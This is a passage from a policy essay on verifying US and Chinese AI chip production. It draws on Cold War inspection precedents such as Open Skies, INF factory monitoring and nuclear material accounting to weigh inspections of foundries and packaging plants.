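Refusing inspections can lead a rival to assume the worst. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Intelligence analysts had little direct evidence, but this didn't reassure them because Iraq had hidden its earlier programmes so well. The United States invaded in 2003. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles also backfired by helping to create American fears of a "missile gap" and support for a larger American missile programme.

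The same could happen with chips. On generous assumptions, SMIC has enough wafer capacity for nearly six times as many chips as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A cautious American planner might prepare for something near that upper limit, or demand that China give up chips it never made. Beijing could avoid that by proving the true number. Baliga and Sjöström also find that the small power sometimes prefers full disclosure, because ambiguity leads some opportunists to attack it by mistake when it is armed.

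The weaker side therefore gains most from openness when its rival is more likely to overestimate it and overreact than to exploit its weakness. China has some reason to fear exploitation more, since Washington already restricts its supply of chips, memory and machines. China also couldn't undo a disclosure, because inspectors would remember what they saw even if it sent them home.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that information can make a rivalry more stable or less. Evidence that the other side isn't preparing an attack reassures both governments, while knowing the exact locations of its missiles makes a first strike more tempting. A trustworthy national total of chips is closer to the reassuring kind of information, while site addresses, supplier lists and yields are more like missile locations. The two governments might get a trustworthy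 total without exposing those details if they could agree on inspections that revealed little else.

### Chinese and American views on verification

Official statements have avoided the subject of verification. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the dialogue they agreed to in September. Both say its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions verification.

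Chinese diplomats have long resisted arms control between unequal arsenals. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join nuclear talks if the United States first came down to China's level. Beijing could make a similar argument about chips while the American lead is so large. Chinese regulators also distrust American hardware. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any. They would probably be just as suspicious of an American device for monitoring chips.

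Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, thinks mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities will be difficult in the near term because of verification problems and a lack of trust. Sun, a fellow at Tsinghua University, recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as assessing cross-border risks. He doesn't mention chip production, but both governments now treat it as a strategic capability.

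His colleague Xiao Qian is more worried about what secrecy could do in a crisis. In her essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she warns that governments may struggle to tell an AI malfunction from an attack, and that this ambiguity could itself be destabilising. She calls for better communication about incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building measures. She also asks Washington to stop treating every AI question as a matter of containing China.

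American officials tend to worry first that China would take advantage of restraint. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote Vice President JD Vance saying in 2025 that he didn't know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause. Verification could in principle address that worry, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio's objection is harder to meet. According to a commentary from Fudan University, he said in May 2026 that it would be "dumb" to sell America's most advanced technology to a country that could "reverse engineer it and leapfrog it". An official who thinks that way will also worry about what Chinese inspectors might learn.

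Some American sceptics doubt that detecting violations would be enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on known violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, the threat of punishment that sustains deals in Coe and Vaynman's model is weaker in practice. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports the charge that Beijing has a history of deception on arms control and would use AI talks to complain about export controls. It concedes that this may be true, and notes that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led China's delegation at the 2024 talks in Geneva.

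Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers binding agreements "with real teeth" probably impossible for now, and suggests that each country instead reduce AI risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two countries would then not need to inspect each other, but they would have little reason to accept burdensome limits on their chips.

Others want more technical experts involved. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) recommend a larger role for American national laboratories, including their own, Sandia, which has a centre for cooperative monitoring. Twelve Chinese and Western scholars have already begun working together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (November 2026) argue that verification could expand what the two countries can agree on. They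 discuss methods based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, but think that finding arrangements both governments would accept will take more research, testing and consultation with officials and industry.

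## Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal and unequal openness

Equal inspection rights can be worth much more to one country than to another. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and photograph each other's territory from the air. The rights were identical, but the Soviet Union, which had kept far more hidden and so had more to lose, refused. In 1992 the United States and Russia signed a treaty with rules meant to make such an exchange fairer, but both have since left it.

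### The offer at Geneva

Eisenhower made his offer on 21 July, at a summit with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union first give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would then let the other photograph its territory from the air, with no limit on the number of pictures. The plan aimed to make it hard to prepare a large surprise attack unnoticed. It would not have removed any weapons, and Eisenhower called it only a beginning.

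Eisenhower acknowledged that nobody had found a method that could confirm the elimination of nuclear weapons, or an accounting check that would show what a state really spent on its armed forces. Many earlier disarmament proposals had therefore promised more than inspectors could verify.

The other three leaders also made proposals, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, a State Department record of the session. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed limits of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and a promise by the four powers not to use nuclear weapons first. He also wanted control posts at large ports and railway junctions, according to a US chronology in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents. Anthony Eden of Britain suggested joint inspection of the forces on both sides of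 the line dividing Europe. Edgar Faure of France wanted states to publish the size of their forces and military budgets, and to let inspectors check the figures before any reductions began. Faure's plan was the closest to a shared count of chips, though Eisenhower's, soon known as Open Skies, is better remembered.

### Equal rights, unequal gains

Eisenhower thought his country would lose almost nothing by the exchange. At breakfast with Eden the day before, he said that the Russians already knew where American installations were and what they did, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955). His example was the Smyth report, the US government's published history of the atomic bomb project. It included a plan of the Hanford plutonium works, which he called "a perfect bomber's map".

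The same reasoning explains why the offer looked worse from Moscow:

gain from inspection = what it reveals − what the inspector already knows

In a hypothetical example, photographs reveal 90 percent of each country's main bases. Moscow already knows of 80 percent of the American bases, and Washington knows of 30 percent of the Soviet ones, so Moscow gains 10 percentage points and Washington gains 60. American officials clearly believed that Washington would learn more than Moscow. According to *Open Skies*, a scholarly article on the proposal, Washington wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and also to penetrate the secrecy around its military.

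General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, led a delegation to the Soviet Union in June 1956. In his *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force*, he told Eisenhower that his hosts had revealed much less about their air force than they could learn about the American one from open sources. The Soviets let the delegation closely inspect only equipment that the Americans probably understood already or that mattered little in modern combat. The delegation met "a blank wall" on the production of long-range bombers.

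Twining recommended carefully controlling any Soviet visits to the United States so that American knowledge of Soviet air power could catch up with Soviet knowledge of the United States. Because the Soviets already knew more, this would have required giving Americans greater access than the Soviets received.

### The Soviet objections

Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, rejected the plan at a buffet straight after the session. Charles Bohlen, the US ambassador in Moscow, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". His *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (Bohlen, 1955) records Khrushchev's view that the flights would merely let both intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, while armaments would stay as they were and might even increase. Time reported two years later that Pravda, the party newspaper, had called the idea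 "spying".

Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would surely have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that was wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. Both arguments had some force, because a photograph showing that bombers are idle also gives an attacker their location.

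In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made more specific objections, which appear in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*. He said the plan left out US allies and US bases abroad, would be enormously expensive, and could not guarantee against a surprise attack without inspectors on the ground. He also said it would give a foreign state information that could help it launch such an attack. Dulles (1955), in his *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, reported that Molotov also complained that the plan would reveal so much that it would frighten people.

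The objection about bases was hard to dismiss because American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from allied airfields, while the Soviet Union had no bases near the United States. In a committee paper in a declassified file, CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955), American intelligence officials also concluded that inspectors might have to look beyond the two countries, because an attack could involve Soviet allies or American forward bases.

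Ground inspection was easier to settle, at least in principle. Eisenhower told Khrushchev that he would accept the Soviet control posts if Moscow accepted his flights, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Khrushchev did not answer. Some Americans had fears too, including Senator William Knowland, who imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during supposedly peaceful flights.

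The two governments also disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Molotov said Moscow could accept aerial inspection in the "concluding stage" of an agreement to reduce forces and ban nuclear weapons. Opening up earlier would have exposed Soviet weaknesses while American forces remained at full strength. Washington wanted inspection before reductions, because otherwise it would have to disarm while trusting a country it couldn't see into. Beijing's stance on nuclear talks is similar to Moscow's and could produce the same deadlock over chips.

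In December 1955 the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to both the American flights and the Soviet ground posts, but Bulganin rejected aerial inspection again in February 1956, according to ICAAD's chronology. That November, Moscow offered a limited version. Papers Past's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks*, a contemporary newspaper report, describes an aerial photography zone extending 500 miles on either side of the East-West border in Europe. The zone would have covered most of NATO's forces on the continent but only the western edge of the Soviet Union, and none of the United States. Moscow combined the offer with proposals for large troop cuts and a ban on nuclear weapons, and the two sides never agreed on the package.

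### What the Americans found without permission

By the time of the summit, the United States was already photographing the Soviet Union without its consent. American military aircraft had been flying over Soviet territory since 1954. In March 1955 the Air Force ordered preparations to send camera-carrying balloons across the Soviet bloc, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above Soviet air defences, made its first test flight less than two weeks after Eisenhower's speech. Khrushchev was therefore right that American intelligence badly wanted the photographs, even if Eisenhower also sincerely wanted to reduce the risk of war.

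The first U-2 crossed into the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, the day before Eisenhower received Twining's report. The most urgent question was how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union had. In the summer of 1955, Soviet M-4 bombers, which NATO called Bisons, had flown over Western observers in Moscow. According to the usual account, the first ten circled back out of sight and returned with eight more, so 18 aircraft looked like 28. American analysts combined such sightings with guesses about factory output, and some expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960.

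That July, U-2 flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. The Soviet Union eventually built fewer than 100 of the bombers. American officials lowered their estimates over the next few years, and the "bomber gap" disappeared.

The missile gap took longer to correct. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to predict how many it would deploy:

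| National Intelligence Estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960; 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Later evidence suggests that even the last figure was too high. The Soviet Union had only about four operational launch pads for its first ICBM, not counting those at its test site.

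The 1958 estimate was so far off partly because it described what Soviet industry could build if the government gave missiles a high enough priority. It was closer to an upper limit on production than to a forecast, but American politicians treated it as a prediction. Politicians could misread estimates based on SMIC's wafer capacity in the same way.

The U-2 made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union in four years, so analysts who found no missile sites in its photographs could not rule out sites elsewhere. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2, which ended the flights. The US secretary of state, Christian Herter, defended them by pointing to Soviet secrecy and Moscow's refusal of Open Skies. A Soviet statement printed by Soviet Weekly (1960) replied that the plan served American intelligence, and accused Herter of treating Soviet defence secrets as something the Pentagon was entitled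 to.

Satellites soon made the argument less important. Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, passed over the United States in October 1957 without US permission. A draft letter to Bulganin in CIA files, written the following month, would have welcomed Soviet observation from space as a form of mutual overflight. In August 1960, the first successful American Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, and the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites by 1962. In 1972, in their first treaties limiting nuclear arms, the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

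The new openness did not reassure Moscow at first. In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. The Americans had corrected a dangerous overestimate of Soviet strength, but they had also shown Moscow that it could no longer bluff. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

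### How the 1992 treaty tried to balance access

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, and it took effect in 2002. By then the largest powers had good satellites, but many smaller members did not.

The treaty used several rules to balance access:

- **Quotas.** Each member had to accept a certain number of flights a year, depending largely on its size, and could not make more flights than it had to accept. The United States had a quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus shared another 42. Portugal's was two.
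- **Sensors.** Cameras could record details no smaller than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The limits were 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Members had to use types of equipment that all of them could buy, and inspectors examined each aircraft.
- **Images.** Any member could obtain copies of the images from any flight, so a country without satellites could see the same evidence as a great power.
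- **Aircraft.** The country under observation could insist on supplying the plane, with the visitors' observers on board. This reduced its fear of hidden sensors.

A member could restrict a flight for safety reasons but could not close an area simply because it was secret. The treaty also covered the European members of NATO, so Russia could photograph American bases there, which largely answered Molotov's objection of 1955.

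These rules equalised members' rights much more than their knowledge. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, but American satellites could already take sharper pictures, so the images were probably less useful to Washington than to most other members. In 2016 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency raised an objection much like Khrushchev's, warning Congress that new digital cameras would help Russia collect valuable information about American infrastructure and military bases.

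### Why both countries left

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, and left in November. It accused Russia of refusing a flight over a large military exercise in 2019 and of limiting flights to 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. American officials also said Russia was using the treaty to gather images that could help it target infrastructure. Russia denied breaking the treaty and complained about American limits on flights over Alaska and Hawaii.

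Another dispute concerned Georgia. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of the border of any non-member country. Russia had recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent countries, so it applied the rule to their borders. Most other members regarded both regions as part of Georgia, so they did not think the rule applied. Better cameras could not resolve this disagreement over whose territory it was.

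Russia announced its withdrawal in January 2021 and left that December, saying the American departure had upset the treaty's balance. The United States could no longer make flights, but its allies could still photograph Russia and might pass on the images. Russia had asked those allies for written guarantees that they would not share the images with the United States and that Russia could still photograph American bases in Europe. It said it had not received satisfactory answers. The rule that any member could see the images had made the treaty fairer, but it gave Russia a reason to leave once the United States was no longer a member.

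### Where the comparison with chips fails

A few good aerial photographs could disprove an estimate of hundreds of bombers or missiles, because bombers stood on airfields and the early ICBMs needed large launch sites. A finished AI chip is small and leaves the plant in a box, so an equivalent of Open Skies for chips would have to let inspectors inside the plants. Those inspections could expose yields and suppliers, whereas the secrets at risk in 1955 were mainly the locations of targets.

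According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, controlling weapons would require inspectors to find all of them at the start and then be sure that nobody was secretly building significant numbers of new ones. A chip agreement would require much the same. Harold Macmillan, then Britain's foreign secretary, warned in November 1955 that with nuclear weapons even a small error or deception could be decisive. This would also be true of chips under a very deep cut, but not under a freeze.

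China might have more to gain from an exchange than the Soviet Union did. Suppose Beijing can estimate Nvidia's 2026 output only to within 15 percent, Washington can estimate Huawei's to within 50 percent, and inspections would reduce both errors to 2 percent. Washington's estimate would improve more in percentage terms, but Beijing would remove uncertainty about 3 million H100-equivalents, compared with 0.42 million for Washington. A Chinese government that worried mainly about total American computing power could therefore see some value in equal inspection rights.

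That gain would depend on where the inspectors could go. If each country opened only the plants on its own soil, Washington could inspect most of Huawei's current supply chain, but Beijing could not inspect the plants in Taiwan and South Korea that American designers depend on. Molotov's complaint about American bases abroad would apply even more strongly to chips, because the uninspected plants would account for most of the output.

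The 1992 treaty dealt with that complaint by including America's allies. South Korea could join a chip agreement in the same way, but Taiwan would be much harder to include because Beijing claims the island as part of China and would be unlikely to sign a treaty that treated Taipei as an equal member. As in Georgia, a dispute over territory could keep inspectors out even if everyone accepted the counting method.

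## Reciprocal monitoring of foundries and packaging plants

An equivalent of the Open Skies Treaty for AI chips would put monitors inside foundries and packaging plants or at their gates. Nuclear inspectors have worked in sensitive factories for decades. Baker (2023) adapted their methods to chip plants in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, to show that a count is possible rather than to recommend one. But the US government could not open the plants in Taiwan and South Korea to monitors on its own authority.

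### From wafer to finished chip

Suppose a foundry starts 1,000 wafers of dies for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which holds two logic dies and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each wafer has room for about 143 dies. The table shows what happens to the batch, assuming that 57 percent of the dies and 80 percent of the packages work.

| Place | What monitors count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry entrance | Blank wafers | 1,000 |
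| Foundry exit | Dies on the finished wafers | 143,000 |
| Die testing | Working and rejected dies | 81,500 working, 61,500 rejected |
| Memory plant exit | HBM stacks sent for packaging | 163,000 |
| Packaging line | Packages started | 40,750 |
| Packaging exit | Finished and failed chips | 32,600 finished, 8,150 failed |

Monitors then check whether the packaging plant used all the parts it received:

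missing dies = opening stock + dies received − 2 × packages started − closing stock

The same calculation applies to memory, with four stacks per package. If the packaging plant reported only 36,000 packages and its inventory had not changed, 9,500 dies and 19,000 stacks would be unaccounted for. To hide the extra chips, a government would have to falsify the records of the foundry, the memory plant and the packaging plant by matching amounts.

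It would be easier to pass off working parts as faulty. If the foundry claimed a yield of 50 percent instead of 57, about 10,000 good dies would vanish from the records, enough for 4,000 finished chips, or 12 percent of the batch. Monitors would therefore have to test some of the rejects and watch the plant destroy the rest. If a fraction *f* of the supposed rejects actually work and monitors test *n* of them at random, then:

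chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If one in eight works, testing 18 gives a 91 percent chance of catching the fraud.

The plants' figures would not match in any single month, because an Ascend chip spends about eight months in production, but monitors could follow each batch using the serial numbers that manufacturers already mark on wafers. Inspectors would not need to be present every day, because a plant could enter its figures in a sealed log before it knew whether inspectors were coming, much like the "mailbox declarations" that Baker says the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses.

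Monitors would also have to tell AI wafers from the phone-processor wafers that SMIC makes with the same equipment. Foundries can see a good deal of their customers' designs, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, so SMIC could label the AI wafers itself. Monitors could check the labels with a camera that reported only die size, since an Ascend 950 die, at about 400 square millimetres, is much larger than a phone processor. Huawei could get around a size rule by building its AI chips from more, smaller dies, so monitors would still need to open a few finished chips.

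Baker considers three ways to produce chips secretly. A plant might under-report what its declared machines make, install extra machines in a hidden room, or operate at an undeclared site. Counters on the machines and checks at the gates would help detect under-reporting, and comparing the building with its plans would help reveal hidden rooms. To find undeclared sites, Baker relies on satellites, suppliers' sales records and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

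Baker tentatively considers the combination highly reliable, largely because similar methods worked for nuclear material. But chip plants handle far more items. By Baker's rough estimate, IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during inventory checks, while Huawei alone is likely to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. Monitors would therefore have to automate most of the counting.

### Why packaging is the natural place to count

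Packaging is the first step that produces a finished AI chip, so monitors at packaging plants can count the same unit that a treaty would limit. Their count would also cover chips made with parts from any source. Huawei has to package its stockpiled TSMC dies and smuggled HBM before it can use them, even though neither appears in the records of SMIC or Chinese memory makers. A packaging count also would not reveal SMIC's yield.

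A packaging count misses any line that monitors don't know about. Suppose China ran an undeclared line that made 300,000 Ascend 950DTs a year, a fifth as many chips as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. At 20 packages per wafer and a yield of 80 percent, the line would process about 1,560 packaging wafers a month. That is around 2 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025, and the line might fit in a corner of an ordinary packaging plant. Every declared line could pass inspection while the true total was 20 percent higher than the declared one.

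The hidden line would still need 750,000 working dies and 1.5 million HBM stacks a year. Monitors at the foundry and the memory plants could notice that these were missing, but only with an exact count. The dies would take about 760 wafers a month, less than 2 percent of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues attribute to SMIC. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a foundry's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, but for SMIC that estimate would be far too loose to reveal 760 missing wafers a month. If the hidden line made the 950PR, which probably does not use HBM, counting HBM stacks would not help either.

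Packaging is also less concentrated than chip fabrication, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying limits on AI training. The paper therefore recommends transporting wafers and dies securely at every step and making the last recorded holder responsible for any that disappear. Under that rule, Beijing could not blame a shortage on an unspecified accident between the foundry and the packaging plant. But the rule could not cover dies that Huawei had hidden before monitoring began.

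### What the treaty proposals say

Scher and Thiergart propose that plants at the key stages of chip production register with a central verifier and document every transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check each plant's capacity and look for unauthorised production. Scher and Thiergart rate these inspections as highly feasible within a year. They are less confident about tracking raw materials and components, which they think would take one to three years, partly because many of the materials may not be specific to AI. All their ratings assume strong political support for an agreement, so they cover technical feasibility rather than the chance that Beijing or Washington would allow it.

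The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has a stricter rule. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of every new AI chip from the fabrication of its logic and memory until its installation in a declared data centre. A plant that the body could not monitor, or had not yet begun to monitor, would have to stop making AI chips until the body approved its monitoring arrangements. The article also allows limits on total production. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip plant to an annex that the negotiators would have to write.

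The halt would give both governments a strong reason to cooperate, because a government that refused inspectors would lose the output. But the draft lets either the United States or China veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, that would let Washington keep SMIC's AI production halted by rejecting every monitoring plan, and Beijing could do the same to TSMC. If production halted on both sides, the United States would lose far more new computing power, since Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's, but China would be unable to catch up.

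A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a production count. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm a shutdown. But Article VI would stop only AI chip production, and satellites cannot show that a busy foundry is making only phone processors. If SMIC refused all monitors, it would have no good way to prove that it was obeying the halt.

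Koopmanschap and Barten think halting production would work today because so few plants make advanced chips and a secret foundry would be too large and complex to build. They expect this to remain true for some years. As AI needs less computing power, though, simpler foundries will be enough for a violation, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Their argument is weaker for packaging, because a secret packaging line would not need the scarce lithography machines that make a secret foundry so hard to build.

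### Guarding the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union have monitored each other's factories before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, each could keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's missile plants, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*. US inspectors went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, and Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities* reported that the inspectors at Magna would stay for up to 13 years.

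Magna had stopped making Pershing motors in June 1987, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, but Votkinsk was still producing the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Americans had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant disguised as an SS-25. The treaty therefore permitted an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage as its railcar left the plant. Both countries could install one, but the Federation records that the Soviets chose not to use theirs at Magna. The Americans did without road and rail scales at Votkinsk.

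Equal treatment was an issue from the first weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. CargoScan caused the most trouble. Its installation ran late, and The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* reports that treaty opponents in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, used the delay to argue that peace could not be verified. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the two sides changed some technical details and procedures in early 1990 to meet Soviet concerns, and that the machine was running by the end of March. A joint commission in Geneva handled disputes from both plants.

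INF monitoring ended in May 2001, when the treaty's 13-year inspection period expired. Russia later violated the treaty with a new cruise missile, but a different manufacturer made it, so monitors at the Votkinsk gates would not have seen it even if they had stayed. Monitors at declared packaging plants would likewise miss chips packaged on an undeclared line elsewhere.

CargoScan shows that an instrument can check one feature of an object without revealing the rest of its design, as a camera that measured only the size of a die would. But inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile, while monitors at a chip plant would have to check almost everything that left, because Huawei's entire daily output, about 4,100 chips, would fit in a van.

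### Uranium in Russia, Argentina and Brazil

In 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, after diluting it into fuel for power stations. American monitors visited the Russian plants that diluted it. Instruments on the pipes measured the flow and enrichment of the weapons-grade uranium, the less enriched uranium used to dilute it, and the mixture. If the first two did not add up to the third, some of the material had gone elsewhere. The balance of dies, memory and finished packages works the same way.

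Russian monitors could visit the American plants that received the fuel to check that it stayed in civilian use. The two countries therefore checked different things at different kinds of plant. Russia did not let the Americans watch it dismantle warheads, so American monitors could confirm that Russia had diluted weapons-grade uranium but not that the uranium came from a weapon. Both governments accepted this gap, and Russia completed the deliveries in 2013. Russia earned about $17 billion from the sale, an incentive that a chip count would not provide.

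Argentina and Brazil went further by inspecting each other. By the late 1980s, both had built uranium enrichment plants that were closed to international inspectors. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to keep accounts of all their nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects both countries.

Argentina enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, and Brazil used centrifuges. ABACC's inspectors did not need to compare the machines, because a common accounting system records how much uranium enters each plant, leaves it and remains there. In 2004 Brazil kept IAEA inspectors from seeing its centrifuges at Resende, saying it wanted to protect its technology. A compromise gave them a better view of the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, but not of the centrifuges themselves. Neither agency has reported that either country diverted material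 to weapons.

SMIC could hide its production machines in the same way and let monitors count what enters and leaves the plant. The political conditions were much easier in South America, though. Argentina and Brazil had nuclear programmes of similar size and had already begun to reconcile. Their presidents had visited each other's enrichment plants before the agency existed.

### The plants in Taiwan and South Korea

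In each of these cases, the inspected countries owned the plants. If American monitors entered SMIC, Beijing would want comparable access to TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, and Washington could only offer to request it. Micron is American, but it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so Tokyo might have to agree as well.

Taiwan would object most strongly. Its national security law protects advanced chipmaking technology, and Chinese-aligned hackers have repeatedly targeted its chip companies. Beijing has also threatened to take Taiwan by force, and Chinese monitors at TSMC could learn which buildings and power lines matter most.

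Scher and colleagues suggest a way around Taiwan's disputed status. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Taipei could similarly declare itself bound by a chip agreement and accept inspections. Beijing has tolerated the nuclear arrangement for decades, so it might accept another that did not treat Taiwan as a state. However, the nuclear inspectors come from an international agency, so the precedent is no reason to think that Taipei would admit Chinese officials.

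South Korea could sign the agreement, but it would probably want to keep foreign monitors away from its production lines, because it restricts the transfer of advanced memory technology abroad. Refusing China outright would be risky, though, because SK Hynix and Samsung both have large memory plants there. An exit count would also require little from the Korean companies, which already know how many HBM stacks they ship.

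### Neutral inspectors, sealed counters or packaging alone

Taipei and Seoul would be more likely to consent if the monitors learned less or were not Chinese. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes a consortium of governments that would monitor the supply chain on behalf of everyone else, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Neutral experts would be hard to find, because many of the people who understand advanced chip plants come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States or China, all of which have a stake in the result. Singapore and Malaysia are more promising, because they have large chip industries and good relations with both powers. Each power could strike names from a list of candidates, but it might still suspect the remaining candidates of working for the other.

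Sealed instruments need fewer people and can run all day. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. At a chip plant, a sealed counter could report one number a day and delete its images. The host would worry that the device contained a hidden transmitter, and the other side would worry that the host had tampered with it.

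The two sides could reduce the first fear by building more counters than they need and letting the host take some apart. If a supplier rigged four of 20 counters and the host dismantled ten at random, the host would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one rigged counter. This works only if the host's engineers can recognise a hidden transmitter. To address the second fear, monitors could seal the counters and compare their totals with hand counts during surprise visits.

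A third option is to monitor only packaging plants. This would expose the fewest secrets and keep inspectors out of the foundries, but Beijing would gain more confidence from it than Washington would. If the United States hid a packaging line, the accounts of TSMC and the memory makers would still show the dies and memory that fed it. Chinese suppliers publish no comparable figures, so Washington would have only the packaging count. To be similarly confident, Washington would need to see more stages of production in China than Beijing needed to see in the American supply chain.

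### An exchange of unlike access

A balanced exchange could combine the three options differently for each country. China would open more stages of production to monitoring, but all on its own territory. The United States would provide more records and arrange access to plants in several countries.

| What monitors need to know | China's contribution | The American contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | American monitors and sealed counters at every declared packaging plant | Neutral inspectors and sealed counters at TSMC and other packaging firms |
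| Logic dies | Sealed counters at SMIC and other foundries that report only the number of working AI dies | TSMC's wafer invoices, checked by neutral auditors |
| Memory | Exit counts at CXMT and XMC | Exit counts at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Existing stocks and sales | An inventory of stored dies and foreign HBM | Quarterly unit counts by model from Nvidia and other chip designers |

Chinese monitors could also visit chip plants in the United States, so that each government had at least some of its own people in the other's country. Neither side would see the other's production machines, and SMIC would not have to report how many wafers it used, which would keep its yield secret. Keeping the yield secret would also prevent monitors from checking SMIC's rejected dies, so they would need another safeguard, such as watching SMIC crush the rejects without recording how many there were.

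The exchange could leave each government unsure about a similar amount of computing power. If Nvidia and Huawei stand in for the two countries, and the count of Nvidia's chips is accurate to within 1 percent, about 230,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) would be in doubt in 2026. On the Chinese side, monitors might miss 5 percent of Huawei's production, or 44,000 H100e, and the inventory might omit half a million old TSMC dies. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, those dies could become 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, worth another 154,000 H100e. The Chinese total in doubt would then be 198,000 H100e.

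Most of the error in the Chinese count would come from the starting inventory rather than the production count. The inventory error would not recur, so Washington's uncertainty about later years could fall to the roughly 44,000 that monitors missed each year. Beijing's uncertainty would grow with Nvidia's output unless the American count became more accurate.

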